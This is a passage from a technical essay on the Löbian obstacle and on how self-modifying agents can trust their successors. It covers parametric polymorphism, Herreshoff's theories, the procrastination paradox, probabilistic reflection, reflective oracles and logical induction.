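3. Now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true of n by step 2. Since n is κ − 1, φ⁻ is true, which is what the new axiom requires.

By induction, the axioms hold for every value of κ. Tκ therefore proves no false sentence about ordinary arithmetic.

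To use the theory, the agent needs a goal that mentions κ. Let the reactor controller's goal be that the core stays cool for the next κ steps, and suppose that building a child takes one step. The child acts only if Tκ proves that the core will then stay cool for κ steps. If κ is positive, the parent can conclude that the core will stay cool for κ − 1 steps after the child takes over. The parent has already checked that the core stays cool during the building step, which brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent therefore meets its own standard by building a child with the same one, and the child can do the same.

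Someone outside the system can set κ to any finite number, such as a trillion, and so conclude that the sequence of agents is safe forever, but the agents themselves can prove only that they are safe for κ steps. One attempt to let κ stand for an infinite ordinal, so that the agents could prove that their sequence never ends, contained an error.

The method is limited because it depends on a goal with a time limit. Suppose that the goal does not mention κ, and that the child acts when it has proved "if κ > 0, the goal will be met". The parent can conclude this only with κ − 1 in place of κ, which gives "if κ > 1, the goal will be met". This is weaker than what the child must prove before acting. The grandparent would have to accept "if κ > 2", so each earlier generation needs a lower standard, and the descent returns. It is also unclear what κ would mean as part of an AI's beliefs about the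 world. An agent couldn't measure κ, and the proof works only because the agent never learns its value.

### Herreshoff's unprovable formula

Marcello Herreshoff's construction reverses the order of the theories, so that each one in an endless series U₀, U₁, U₂, … contains the schema for the next rather than for a weaker theory. A parent with Uₙ can then approve a child with Uₙ₊₁, and so on indefinitely.

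Suppose each theory in the sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, … contains a schema asserting that the next theory is sound. If all the theories are built alike, they are inconsistent. U₀ can prove that any proof in U₀ becomes a proof in U₁ when every index in it is increased by one. So for any φ that does not mention the indices, U₀ can prove that if U₀ proves φ, then U₁ proves φ too. Since U₀ also contains the schema for U₁, it can prove that if U₀ proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, U₀ then proves every such φ, including false ones.

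Herreshoff prevented the shift by attaching a condition ψ(n) to the schema, so that the axioms of Uₙ become

ψ(n) → (□[Uₙ₊₁]φ → φ).

PA must be able to prove every instance ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, or the agents could not use their axioms. But it must not be able to prove that ψ holds for all numbers, or the shift would work again. One such formula ψ(n) states that n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, PA proves each instance, because a program can check it. The statement for all n is that ZF is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem implies that PA cannot prove this.

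The argument that U₀ is consistent uses a somewhat stronger theory, PA⁺, which can also express the truth of arithmetical sentences. Suppose that U₀ proves a contradiction. Then the proof uses a false axiom, which must be one of the new ones. For that axiom to be false, ψ(0) must be true and U₁ must prove something false. The proof in U₁ must then also use a false axiom, so ψ(1) is true and U₂ proves something false, and so on. Hence ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent. This reasoning can be carried out in PA⁺. If U₀ were inconsistent, PA⁺ could therefore prove that ZF is consistent by verifying the contradiction in U₀. But ZF can prove everything that PA⁺ proves about arithmetic, so ZF would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZF is consistent. U₀ is therefore consistent.

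U₀ avoids the descent, but it proves that ZF is inconsistent. It can prove that if ψ held for all numbers, the shift would work and a contradiction would follow. So it proves that ψ fails for some number, which means that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. An agent with this theory could check one number after another, find each time that it does not encode a contradiction, and still act on the theorem that some number does. An agent's theory evidently needs to be more than consistent, since a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

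### Putting off a task for ever

The false theorem about ZF may seem too remote to affect what an agent does. However, the same construction can mislead an agent about a simple task. Suppose that a line of agents has to press a button at some time, and any time will do. The agent at step n uses Uₙ. If it finds a proof that waiting will lead to somebody pressing the button, it waits and hands over to the agent at step n + 1. Otherwise it presses the button. It can reason as follows:

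1. If I wait, the next agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses the button, the task is done.
3. If it waits, it will have proved in Uₙ₊₁ that waiting leads to somebody pressing the button.
4. My theory contains the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁, so in this case too somebody will press the button.

The agent has found its proof, so it waits. Each later agent finds its predecessor's proof with the numbers increased by one, so it waits too. No agent ever presses the button, although each has proved that some agent will.

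This is the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in a 2013 note. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In their model, some naive designs can put off an important task forever, and others meet the Löbian obstacle, which MIRI's summary describes as a failure to justify even obviously safe rewrites. The paradox shows that complete trust between successive agents can be a mistake even when every agent follows its rule perfectly, so the restriction that Löb's theorem places on such trust is more than an annoyance.

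The weaker designs do press the button. In the sequence of agents using T₂, T₁ and T₀, the first two can wait, but the third cannot prove that a successor that also uses T₀ would act, so it presses the button itself. With parametric polymorphism, the natural goal is to press the button within the next κ steps. An agent that wants to wait must prove that waiting is compatible with this goal for every κ. If κ is 0, somebody has to press the button now, so no such proof exists and the agent presses it immediately.

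The paradox also affects only certain goals. Suppose one of Herreshoff's theories proved that the reactor core will never overheat, although it will overheat at step 500. If a program can calculate what happens in the environment, PA can prove what happens in the first 500 steps, including that the core overheats. The theory contains PA, so it would prove a contradiction, but the theory is consistent. Its theorems are therefore reliable for any goal whose failure would show at some definite time. "The core never overheats" is such a goal, but "somebody presses the button eventually" is not, because at every step someone could still press it later. With a deadline of step 100, the last agent can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Designers could avoid the paradox by giving every task a deadline, if they can state all of an agent's goals in that form.

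There are positive results besides these repairs. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that Fallenstein and Soares had already shown that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic properties. Soares proves that causal graphs, which represent what influences what, are one such environment if they have a specific structure.

### Changing the rules for knowledge

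The proof of Löb's theorem uses only the diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions, so one could try to describe agents by a notion of knowledge or belief for which one of these fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) takes this approach. Its starting point is that the standard logics of knowledge and belief already have the problem. In these logics, Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". They usually have a distribution axiom like D2, a rule like D1 by which the agent knows every theorem (necessitation), and positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ, which corresponds to D3. If the language also contains Löb's self-referential sentence, Löb's theorem follows for K or B.

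For knowledge this is fatal at once. The standard logic S5 has the truth axiom Kφ → φ, so the agent knows that axiom, and by Löb's theorem it knows φ, for every φ. The standard logic of belief, KD45, has no truth axiom, and requires only that the agent does not believe contradictions. Let ⊥ be a contradiction:

1. ¬B⊥, because beliefs are consistent.
2. B⊥ → ⊥, since the first half is false.
3. B(B⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
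4. B⊥, by Löb's theorem, which contradicts line 1.

Ahrenbach calls this a crash and offers two logics that avoid it, *Reasonable* and *Supported* Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic. He is unwilling to give up the axiom that knowledge is true, so the natural axiom to drop is positive introspection. Without it, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. He must also drop negative introspection, the axiom that when an agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't, because this and the truth axiom together imply positive introspection.

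Avoiding Löb's theorem is not always enough to keep a logic consistent. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know D. But this is equivalent to D, so we have proved D, and by necessitation the agent knows it. This contradiction is the knower paradox, and it uses no introspection. A logic with the truth axiom and necessitation therefore needs a further restriction, for example on which self-referential sentences it contains. Ahrenbach argues against excluding such sentences, because humans can think about them and game theorists define common knowledge by self-reference ("φ, and everybody knows this sentence"). The second reason is weak. The definition of common knowledge does not provide a sentence like Löb's or D, so logicians have been able to add common knowledge to S5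 consistently.

A more basic limit of this approach is that a logician can choose the axioms for K but not the properties of proof in PA. D3 holds for proof in PA whatever modal axioms are chosen, so the reactor controller still meets the obstacle if its rule is "act when you have a proof". To benefit from a Löb-safe logic, it would need a rule based on some other kind of knowledge and a way to determine when it has such knowledge. Ahrenbach's logics are at best computable as systems of axioms, and on their own they do not give a design for an agent.

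### One proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov's logic of proofs keeps ordinary proof but makes it explicit. Instead of □φ, which only states that some proof exists, it uses sentences of the form t:φ, "t is a proof of φ", where t is a particular proof. For every particular t and φ, PA proves

t:φ → φ.

If t is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ and therefore the implication. If t is not a proof of φ, PA proves this by calculation, and the implication follows because its first half is false. The argument is constructive because anyone who has t can write out the required proof.

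This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. PA proves the implication for each t separately, but in general it cannot prove the single sentence "for every t, if t is a proof of φ, then φ", which is equivalent to □φ → φ. Herreshoff's formula ψ is similar in that every instance is provable but the general statement is not.

A parent agent can use the difference if it stays involved. The child searches for a proof that opening a valve is safe and sends it to the parent, who checks it and gives permission. Both can use the same theory, and the child can be far better at finding proofs. Since checking is feasible, the parent's share of the work has the highest of the four grades, which no other repair in this section reaches. But neither the child nor any later generation can ever act alone. If the parent built the checker into the child and left, it would have to prove beforehand that everything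 the checker accepts will be true, and it would need the soundness schema again.

### Does trust require a proof of soundness?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* rejects the demand for such a proof, because the parent already acts on its own reasoning without a proof that this reasoning is sound. Symbols in a formal theory have no meaning until someone connects them with things in the world, and no proof inside the theory can guarantee that the connection is correct. A chess program that does not know about castling will draw false conclusions about some positions, however well it reasons. The essay compares this with Hume's problem of induction, that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about the world. Every agent must therefore believe, outside its formal theory L, that proofs in L lead to truths. That belief covers any proof in L, whoever found it, so as long as the child acts only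 on valid proofs in L, the parent need not care what else the child believes, or even whether it privately uses a different or inconsistent theory.

A commenter replied that the belief that L is sound has to be somewhere in the agent if it affects what the agent does. Let L′ be L together with this belief. An agent that decides by L′ can trust agents that decide by L, but not agents like itself that decide by L′. The author answered that both agents may reason in L′ but will accept only proofs in L. The commenter thought this merely restated the obstacle, because the agents would still decide by a stronger theory than the one they endorse. He added that the obstacle applies only to proofs an agent must trust before seeing them, and that an agent can accept a successor's proof without difficulty when it can see the proof.

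The example with three generations supports the commenter. Suppose the parent uses L′ to approve a child that acts only on proofs in L. To build a grandchild of its own kind, the child must believe that L is sound. If it may act on that belief, it no longer acts only on proofs in L, and the parent's approval does not cover it. If it may not, it cannot build the grandchild. The essay's proposal therefore gives one generation of trust, just as T₁ and T₀ did. The essay is right that human designers can accept PA as sound from outside, and that an agent can hand over mathematical questions to a faster machine. But neither case requires the machine to approve successors like itself.

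The commenter allowed for a more radical answer, to stop describing an agent's basic decisions by formal logic. The parent would then need only a good enough expectation about its child, rather than certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they choose whatever has the best average outcome by their own probabilities.

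## Can probabilities remove the paradoxes of self-reference, and can they be computed?

An agent that wants to trust its successor would like to believe the single sentence that everything the successor concludes is true. The soundness schema has to state this belief as an infinite list, because the language of arithmetic contains no formula for "true". Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory that contains PA can define its own truth. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried to get round this theorem by replacing truth with probability in a draft paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. This result is also the non-constructive one in section 4.3 of the tiling paper that the critic and the defenders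 disagreed about in 2013.

### From truth to probability

Suppose that T had a formula True(x) that worked as a definition of truth, so that for every sentence φ

T ⊢ True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L, the liar, for which T ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). If we substitute L for φ in the line above, T proves that L is equivalent to its own negation, so T is inconsistent. This argument does not apply to the provability formula □ because, by Löb's theorem, T does not prove □φ → φ in general.

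*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's guide to the 2013 paper, mentions two older responses. One is a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth only for the languages below it, much as T₂ could justify trust in T₁ but not in itself. The other gives some sentences a third value, "undefined", but this makes many ordinary sentences undefined along with the liar. A probability between 0 and 1 keeps more information about such sentences than "undefined" does.

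A probability assignment P gives every sentence a number. It is coherent if it gives tautologies 1 and contradictions 0, gives equivalent sentences the same number, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The draft left out the condition on equivalent sentences, which readers of the walkthrough found to be necessary. A coherent assignment is equivalent to a probability distribution over complete theories, which settle every sentence. To draw a theory from this distribution, we go through all sentences in order. Whenever the sentences chosen so far leave φ open, we add either φ, with its conditional probability given those sentences, or ¬φ. The probability that the finished theory contains φ is then P(φ).

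Let P also be certain of every theorem of T, where "certain" means that it gives them probability 1. To let the assignment have beliefs about itself, we add a symbol Pr to the language. P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, and Pr(⌜φ⌝) is the expression that stands for this probability inside a sentence. Ideally the two would match perfectly:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1, for all rational a and b.

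No coherent assignment satisfies this. Let G be a sentence equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. If the match were perfect, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when P assigned probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. But that sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be below 1 exactly when it equalled 1.

Christiano's principle keeps only one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is below p", or Pr(⌜G⌝) < p, where 0 < p ≤ 1.

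1. If P(G) were above p, P would be certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) > p, and so certain that G is false. P(G) would then be 0, which is not above p.
2. If P(G) were below p, P would be certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) < p, and so certain that G is true. P(G) would then be 1, which is not below p.
3. So P(G) = p.

The third case causes no contradiction because the principle does not cover exact values. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the announcement on LessWrong, works through the example p = 0.3. The assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that its probability for G lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001. It gives a 30% chance that this value is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly above.

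### The price of an infinitesimal error

With p = 1, the same reasoning gives P(G) = 1. Since G is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, the assignment gives probability 1 to the false claim that its probability for G is below 1. The error is smaller than any ordinary positive number, because the assignment also gives probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. So in almost every theory that the lottery could draw, the gap between Pr(⌜G⌝) and 1 is positive but smaller than 1/n for every such n. T proves that any positive quantity is larger than 1/N for some whole number N, so the assignment must give probability 1 to the existence of whole numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. It therefore gives the standard model of arithmetic probability 0. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* treats such questions by turning the assignment into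 a measure on sets of complete theories. An agent with beliefs of this kind can be certain that somebody will eventually press the button and still give probability 0 to every particular step, which leaves room for the procrastination paradox.

A coherent assignment P also cannot be certain of both the general statement of its own reflection principle and the rules of probability for Pr. Suppose it were, and let G again be the sentence with p = 1. P is certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, so by the principle it would also be certain that the sentence "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P would be certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1 as well, which would make it incoherent. An agent whose beliefs are given by P therefore satisfies the principle but cannot rely on that fact, and it would have the same difficulty with a successor that used the same assignment.

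A commenter on the announcement found another problem in a simple choice. Let G be equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and option B pays 5. A is worth 9 on average. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. Its probability of choosing A is then infinitesimal, and the principle doesn't limit the ratio of two infinitesimals. The probability of G, given that the agent chooses A, can therefore exceed one half. This makes A look worse than B, so the agent chooses B, as it was certain it would. Another participant had run into similar problems and concluded that the principle was too weak for agents that compare actions in this way.

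Philosophers have other ways to handle self-referential probability. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. A paradoxical sentence may then have only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. Christiano's principle always gives a single number, but the resulting beliefs about that number are slightly false.

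### Why such an assignment exists

The proof treats each assignment as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence.

1. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of all theorems of T. By Tychonoff's theorem the whole space is compact, which here means that any infinite sequence of points has a subsequence whose coordinates all converge. A is a closed part of the space, so it is compact too. It is also convex, because the average of two assignments in A is again in A.
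2. For any assignment Q in A, collect all true statements of the form a < Q(φ) < b and write them with the symbol Pr. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of every statement in the collection. These are the assignments that describe Q accurately.
3. f(Q) is never empty. Any finite number of these statements only requires Pr to take values in certain intervals, and T says nothing about Pr that could prevent this.
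4. f has what topologists call a closed graph. Suppose that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, that each Pₙ describes Qₙ accurately, and that P₁, P₂, … converge to P. If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b from some n onwards, so each later Pₙ is certain of the corresponding statement. Hence P is certain of it too.
5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its infinite-dimensional version, states that such an f has a point P that belongs to f(P). This P describes itself accurately, which is the reflection principle.

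In one dimension the fifth step is easy to picture, because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must cross the diagonal. The fourth step explains why the principle uses strict inequalities. Exact statements could become true only in the limit, as "at most 0.7" does for the sequence 0.71, 0.701, 0.7001, …, which converges to 0.7 although every number in it is larger. The third step restricts the theorem to theories T whose axioms don't mention Pr. A participant in the discussion pointed out that set theory must then do without axioms that use Pr to form new sets.

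The first and last steps give no algorithm. To pick out a convergent subsequence, one has to know which half of an interval contains infinitely many terms of the sequence, and checking finitely many terms cannot settle that. The usual proofs of the fixed-point theorem find approximate fixed points and then choose a convergent subsequence of them, so they have the same problem. The axiom of choice matters less than the critic of 2013 supposed. Tychonoff's theorem needs it for products of arbitrary spaces, but a language has only countably many sentences, and mathematicians can prove without it that a product of countably many intervals is compact.

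*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledged at the outset that there was no algorithm. By its account, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the group spent most of its time proving that successive versions could not work. A version that seemed workable appeared a day after the workshop was due to end. The announcement added that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

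### No program can compute it

That computable version is impossible. Suppose a program could calculate P(φ) to within 1/4 for every sentence φ. Let it label φ "high" if its estimate is at least 1/2, and "low" otherwise. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "the program labels G low".

1. If the program labels G high, T can repeat the calculation and prove that G is false. Then P(G) = 0, the estimate is at most 1/4, and the label should have been low.
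2. If the program labels G low, T can repeat the calculation and prove G. Then P(G) = 1, the estimate is at least 3/4, and the label should have been high.

So no such program exists, even for very rough estimates. The argument doesn't use the reflection principle, so it applies to every coherent assignment that is certain of all theorems of a consistent theory containing PA, including those that assign no probabilities to statements about themselves. The critic was right that nobody could compute the object of section 4.3, although the reason is unrelated to the axiom of choice.

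By the same argument, a program that assigns probabilities cannot be certain of every theorem at any finite time. But the probability it assigns to each theorem can approach 1 as it runs, as it does for logical inductors.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

One participant in the 2013 discussion suggested using the new principle to rebuild classical game theory. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) did so with programs in place of sentences. Its example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's code. If each could predict the other, neither could settle on a choice, because the loser would always want to switch. If each simulates the other,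 both run forever. Game theorists let players randomise, but then treat them as special objects outside the ordinary laws of the environment.

Computer scientists call a hypothetical device that answers questions for a program an oracle. A *reflective* oracle O answers questions about programs that may themselves call O. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability above p. For programs that always stop and return 0 or 1, there are two conditions:

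- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers no.

When the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any chance of yes, and it makes a fresh random choice at each call.

Suppose a program queries the oracle O about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then does the opposite, returning 0 if O answers yes and 1 if O answers no. If O answers yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, O would have to answer yes every time, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below 0.5, O would have to answer no every time, making 1 − q equal to 1. Only q = 0.5 is consistent, because the program then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5 and neither condition forces O's answer. If the program uses 0.3 as the threshold instead, O must answer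 yes 70% of the time, and the program returns 1 with probability 0.3. These are the same numbers as in the 30% sentence, with real randomness in place of an infinitesimal uncertainty.

An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions without simulating other agents. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and scale these to utilities of 1 and 0.75. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the utilities of the two actions. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Here it is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers no when asked whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and the agent takes action 0. If the environment contains other agents that choose the same way, E may run their programs, each of which makes one call to the oracle and stops.

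Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Conversely, for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

Their general existence proof repeats the method of 2013. Each point of the infinite product space now specifies the probability of yes for every question and the probability that each program returns 1, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives a point where the two agree. They also give a constructive proof for finite cases. For n questions about programs that each make at most B calls, all to questions on the same list, one can write down a game with n(2B + 1) players in which any equilibrium gives suitable answers. The program that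 does the opposite needs a game with three players, and ten programs that each make up to five calls need one with 110. An algorithm can approximate an equilibrium to any accuracy, so these finite oracles are computable. They are not known to be feasible, because nobody has found a polynomial-time method for computing equilibria in general.

### A search that settles down

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an algorithm that converges to an oracle for all questions at once. The oracle O also handles programs that may never stop. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, O must answer yes for every p below 0.2 and no for every p above 0.5. Between these values, any answer is allowed.

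The algorithm lists all possible questions and builds a table of answers. At stage k, the table gives the probability of a yes answer to each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a table, the algorithm runs the program in each of those questions for at most k steps, uses the table to answer any calls to the oracle, and adds up the probabilities of the outputs. If the table breaks one of the two conditions, the algorithm rejects it. Otherwise it looks for a table at stage k + 1 that agrees with the old one up to rounding and passes the longer test. If there is none, it goes back and tries another table at an earlier stage.

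A program that runs out of steps, or whose next move depends on the rounding error, counts as giving no output. The test can therefore miss a violation, but it never rejects the rounded version of a genuine reflective oracle. Such an oracle exists, so the search can always continue. Since each stage has only finitely many tables, the algorithm can return to any given stage only finitely often. Every entry in the table eventually stops changing, and the final entries converge to a reflective oracle. The algorithm is explicit, but the proof that the search can always continue relies on the non-constructive theorem of 2015.

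No reflective oracle is computable, so this grade is the best possible. Suppose a program could calculate O's chance of yes to within 1/3. Then another program, using no randomness, could calculate this chance for a question about itself and do the opposite. Because that program isn't random, the oracle would have to answer the question with a definite yes or no. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell which, so the program could make the answer wrong. The paradox returns because the program now has the chance itself, whereas a call to the oracle gives only one random answer. Leike and colleagues also show that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether other programs stop. The obvious question fails because, for a program that returns 1 if it stops and otherwise runs forever, an oracle may answer yes whether or not the program stops.

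The same kind of search works for Christiano's reflection principle, provided that a program can list the axioms of T. Each requirement on P (a rule of probability, certainty about one theorem, or one instance of the principle) concerns only a few sentences, and any violation can be detected from a sufficiently accurate approximation. A program can try approximate values for the first k sentences, reject those that break a requirement found so far, and backtrack when no candidates remain. By the 2013 theorem, some assignment passes every test, so the values converge. The probability assignment of section 4.3 is therefore limit-computable, which is one grade above what its original proof established and well short of "as uncomputable as possible".

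### Agents that expect each other

The first substantial use of these oracles was on a problem about learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if each player chooses the best response to its beliefs and gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Beliefs that meet the second condition contain a *grain of truth*. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

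In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. When the game is repeated, a small class of strategies contains a best response to any belief about which of them the other player is using. For every t, the class contains the strategy that cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the version with no step limit, which never defects first. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the class no longer contains a best response to every belief. An agent that reasons about a class of programs usually has to be more powerful than all of them. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) considered it a fundamental flaw of Hutter's AIXI that its environments cannot contain systems as powerful as AIXI itself.

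Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. Suppose the class contains every strategy that a randomising program can carry out with calls to O. A Bayesian agent starts with a weight for each program and updates the weights as it observes the other agents. A program that calls O can calculate these weights and choose the better of two actions by comparing a probability with one half, as in the example with $20 and $15. So the best response to beliefs about the class is also in the class, and agents of equal power can give each other's true policies positive probability.

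This does not guarantee good play when the agents don't know which game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second wins a third of the time and could win every time by playing tails, tails, heads. It never tries, because its initial beliefs give a very high probability to a permanent reward of zero if it departs from its habit. The first agent has similar beliefs, so neither tests them, even though both have a grain of truth.

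Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again, so it keeps exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that limit-computable agents of this kind can approach an equilibrium in any computable game, known or unknown. More precisely, for any small margin, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of the best response tends to 1. The agents may still respond badly to situations that never come up, which they have no chance to learn about.

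Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, repaired and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, because it concentrated on unknown games. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players converge in known repeated games, and they extend the oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number. This extension required a stricter rule for programs that may not stop, under which the oracle has to act as if the missing probability belonged to definite outputs. In the example above, it might treat the program as returning 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Another application is an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy, which can choose actions by predicting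 itself instead of planning ahead.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles to model universes that contain the agents predicting them, and compares these oracles with reflective universal inductors. Both give the embedded agents a grain of truth. With an oracle, agents can plan over an infinite future, and agents with different initial beliefs can share one oracle. With inductors, computational limits restrict agents to planning a fixed number of steps ahead. However, inductors exclude the probability that a program never halts, which a reflective oracle has to assign to some output.

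### Acting on an answer that may change

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of approximation. A quantity is *estimable* if a program can calculate it to any accuracy chosen in advance. It is *limit-computable* if a program's successive answers converge to it, but then nobody may know how accurate the current answer is. This difference is crucial for a designer. If an agent can query a reflective oracle, its beliefs are estimable, because each question halves the interval in which a probability can lie, and ten questions fix it to within a thousandth. All the difficulty is in computing the oracle, which is only limit-computable.

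A designer could not add a stopping rule later. If a program could work out how long the search must run to give an accurate answer, it could run the search for that long, and the oracle would be computable. Leike and colleagues compare a limit-computable method with an "anytime algorithm", which a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. But an ordinary anytime algorithm is useful because its early answers are usually good, and no theorem here shows that a limit-computable method's early answers are too. The number of possible tables also grows very fast. At stage ten there are more than 10³⁰, and they cover only ten questions.

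Revising an answer is harmless in a mathematical search, but an agent that has acted on the answer may be unable to undo the result. The reactor controller could approve a new controller because of the table at stage 1,000, and the new controller could melt the core before the search backtracks at stage 1,001. The convergence theorems do not cover this case, because they show only that play improves over an endless game when the agents use the finished oracle from their first move.

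The agents also have to share one oracle. Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor and each can keep left or right. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left, and another for both to keep right, and each equilibrium corresponds to a different reflective oracle. Two companies that ran the search with differently ordered lists of questions could end up with different oracles, and their robots would collide even though both searches had converged.

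A designer does get a consistent specification. The existence theorems show that an agent can have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, and that equally powerful agents can model each other without an infinite regress. Before 2013 it was reasonable to suspect that such beliefs were as impossible as a definition of truth, and that such modeling would always lead to a regress. The searches show that programs can approach the objects that the theorems prove to exist. Wyeth and colleagues accordingly describe computability theory as only a conceptual tool in their results, which solve a problem in game theory.

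## What does logical induction compute, and does it let an agent trust its successors?

An agent that has to act today needs reasonable beliefs about sentences it has not yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is then a theorem of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program whose probabilities may be incoherent on any given day but become coherent in the limit. The hard part is to have good probabilities before the proofs arrive, since a program can easily get the theorems right in the limit by waiting for their proofs.

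### A market in sentences

We can imagine a market that opens once a day and sells shares in sentences. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the probability the program assigns to φ that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes theorems. For PA, we can suppose that by day n it has published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

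A trader is a program that receives the number n and writes an order for day n. It must run in time polynomial in n, so it can run for longer each day. The order specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. These amounts must depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly. For example, a trader might compare the prices of φ and ¬¬φ. If φ is five cents cheaper, it buys 0.05 shares of φ and sells 0.05 shares of ¬¬φ.

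Some traders will hold shares in sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. Those shares never pay out, so we calculate a trader's net worth in every *plausible world*, meaning every way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

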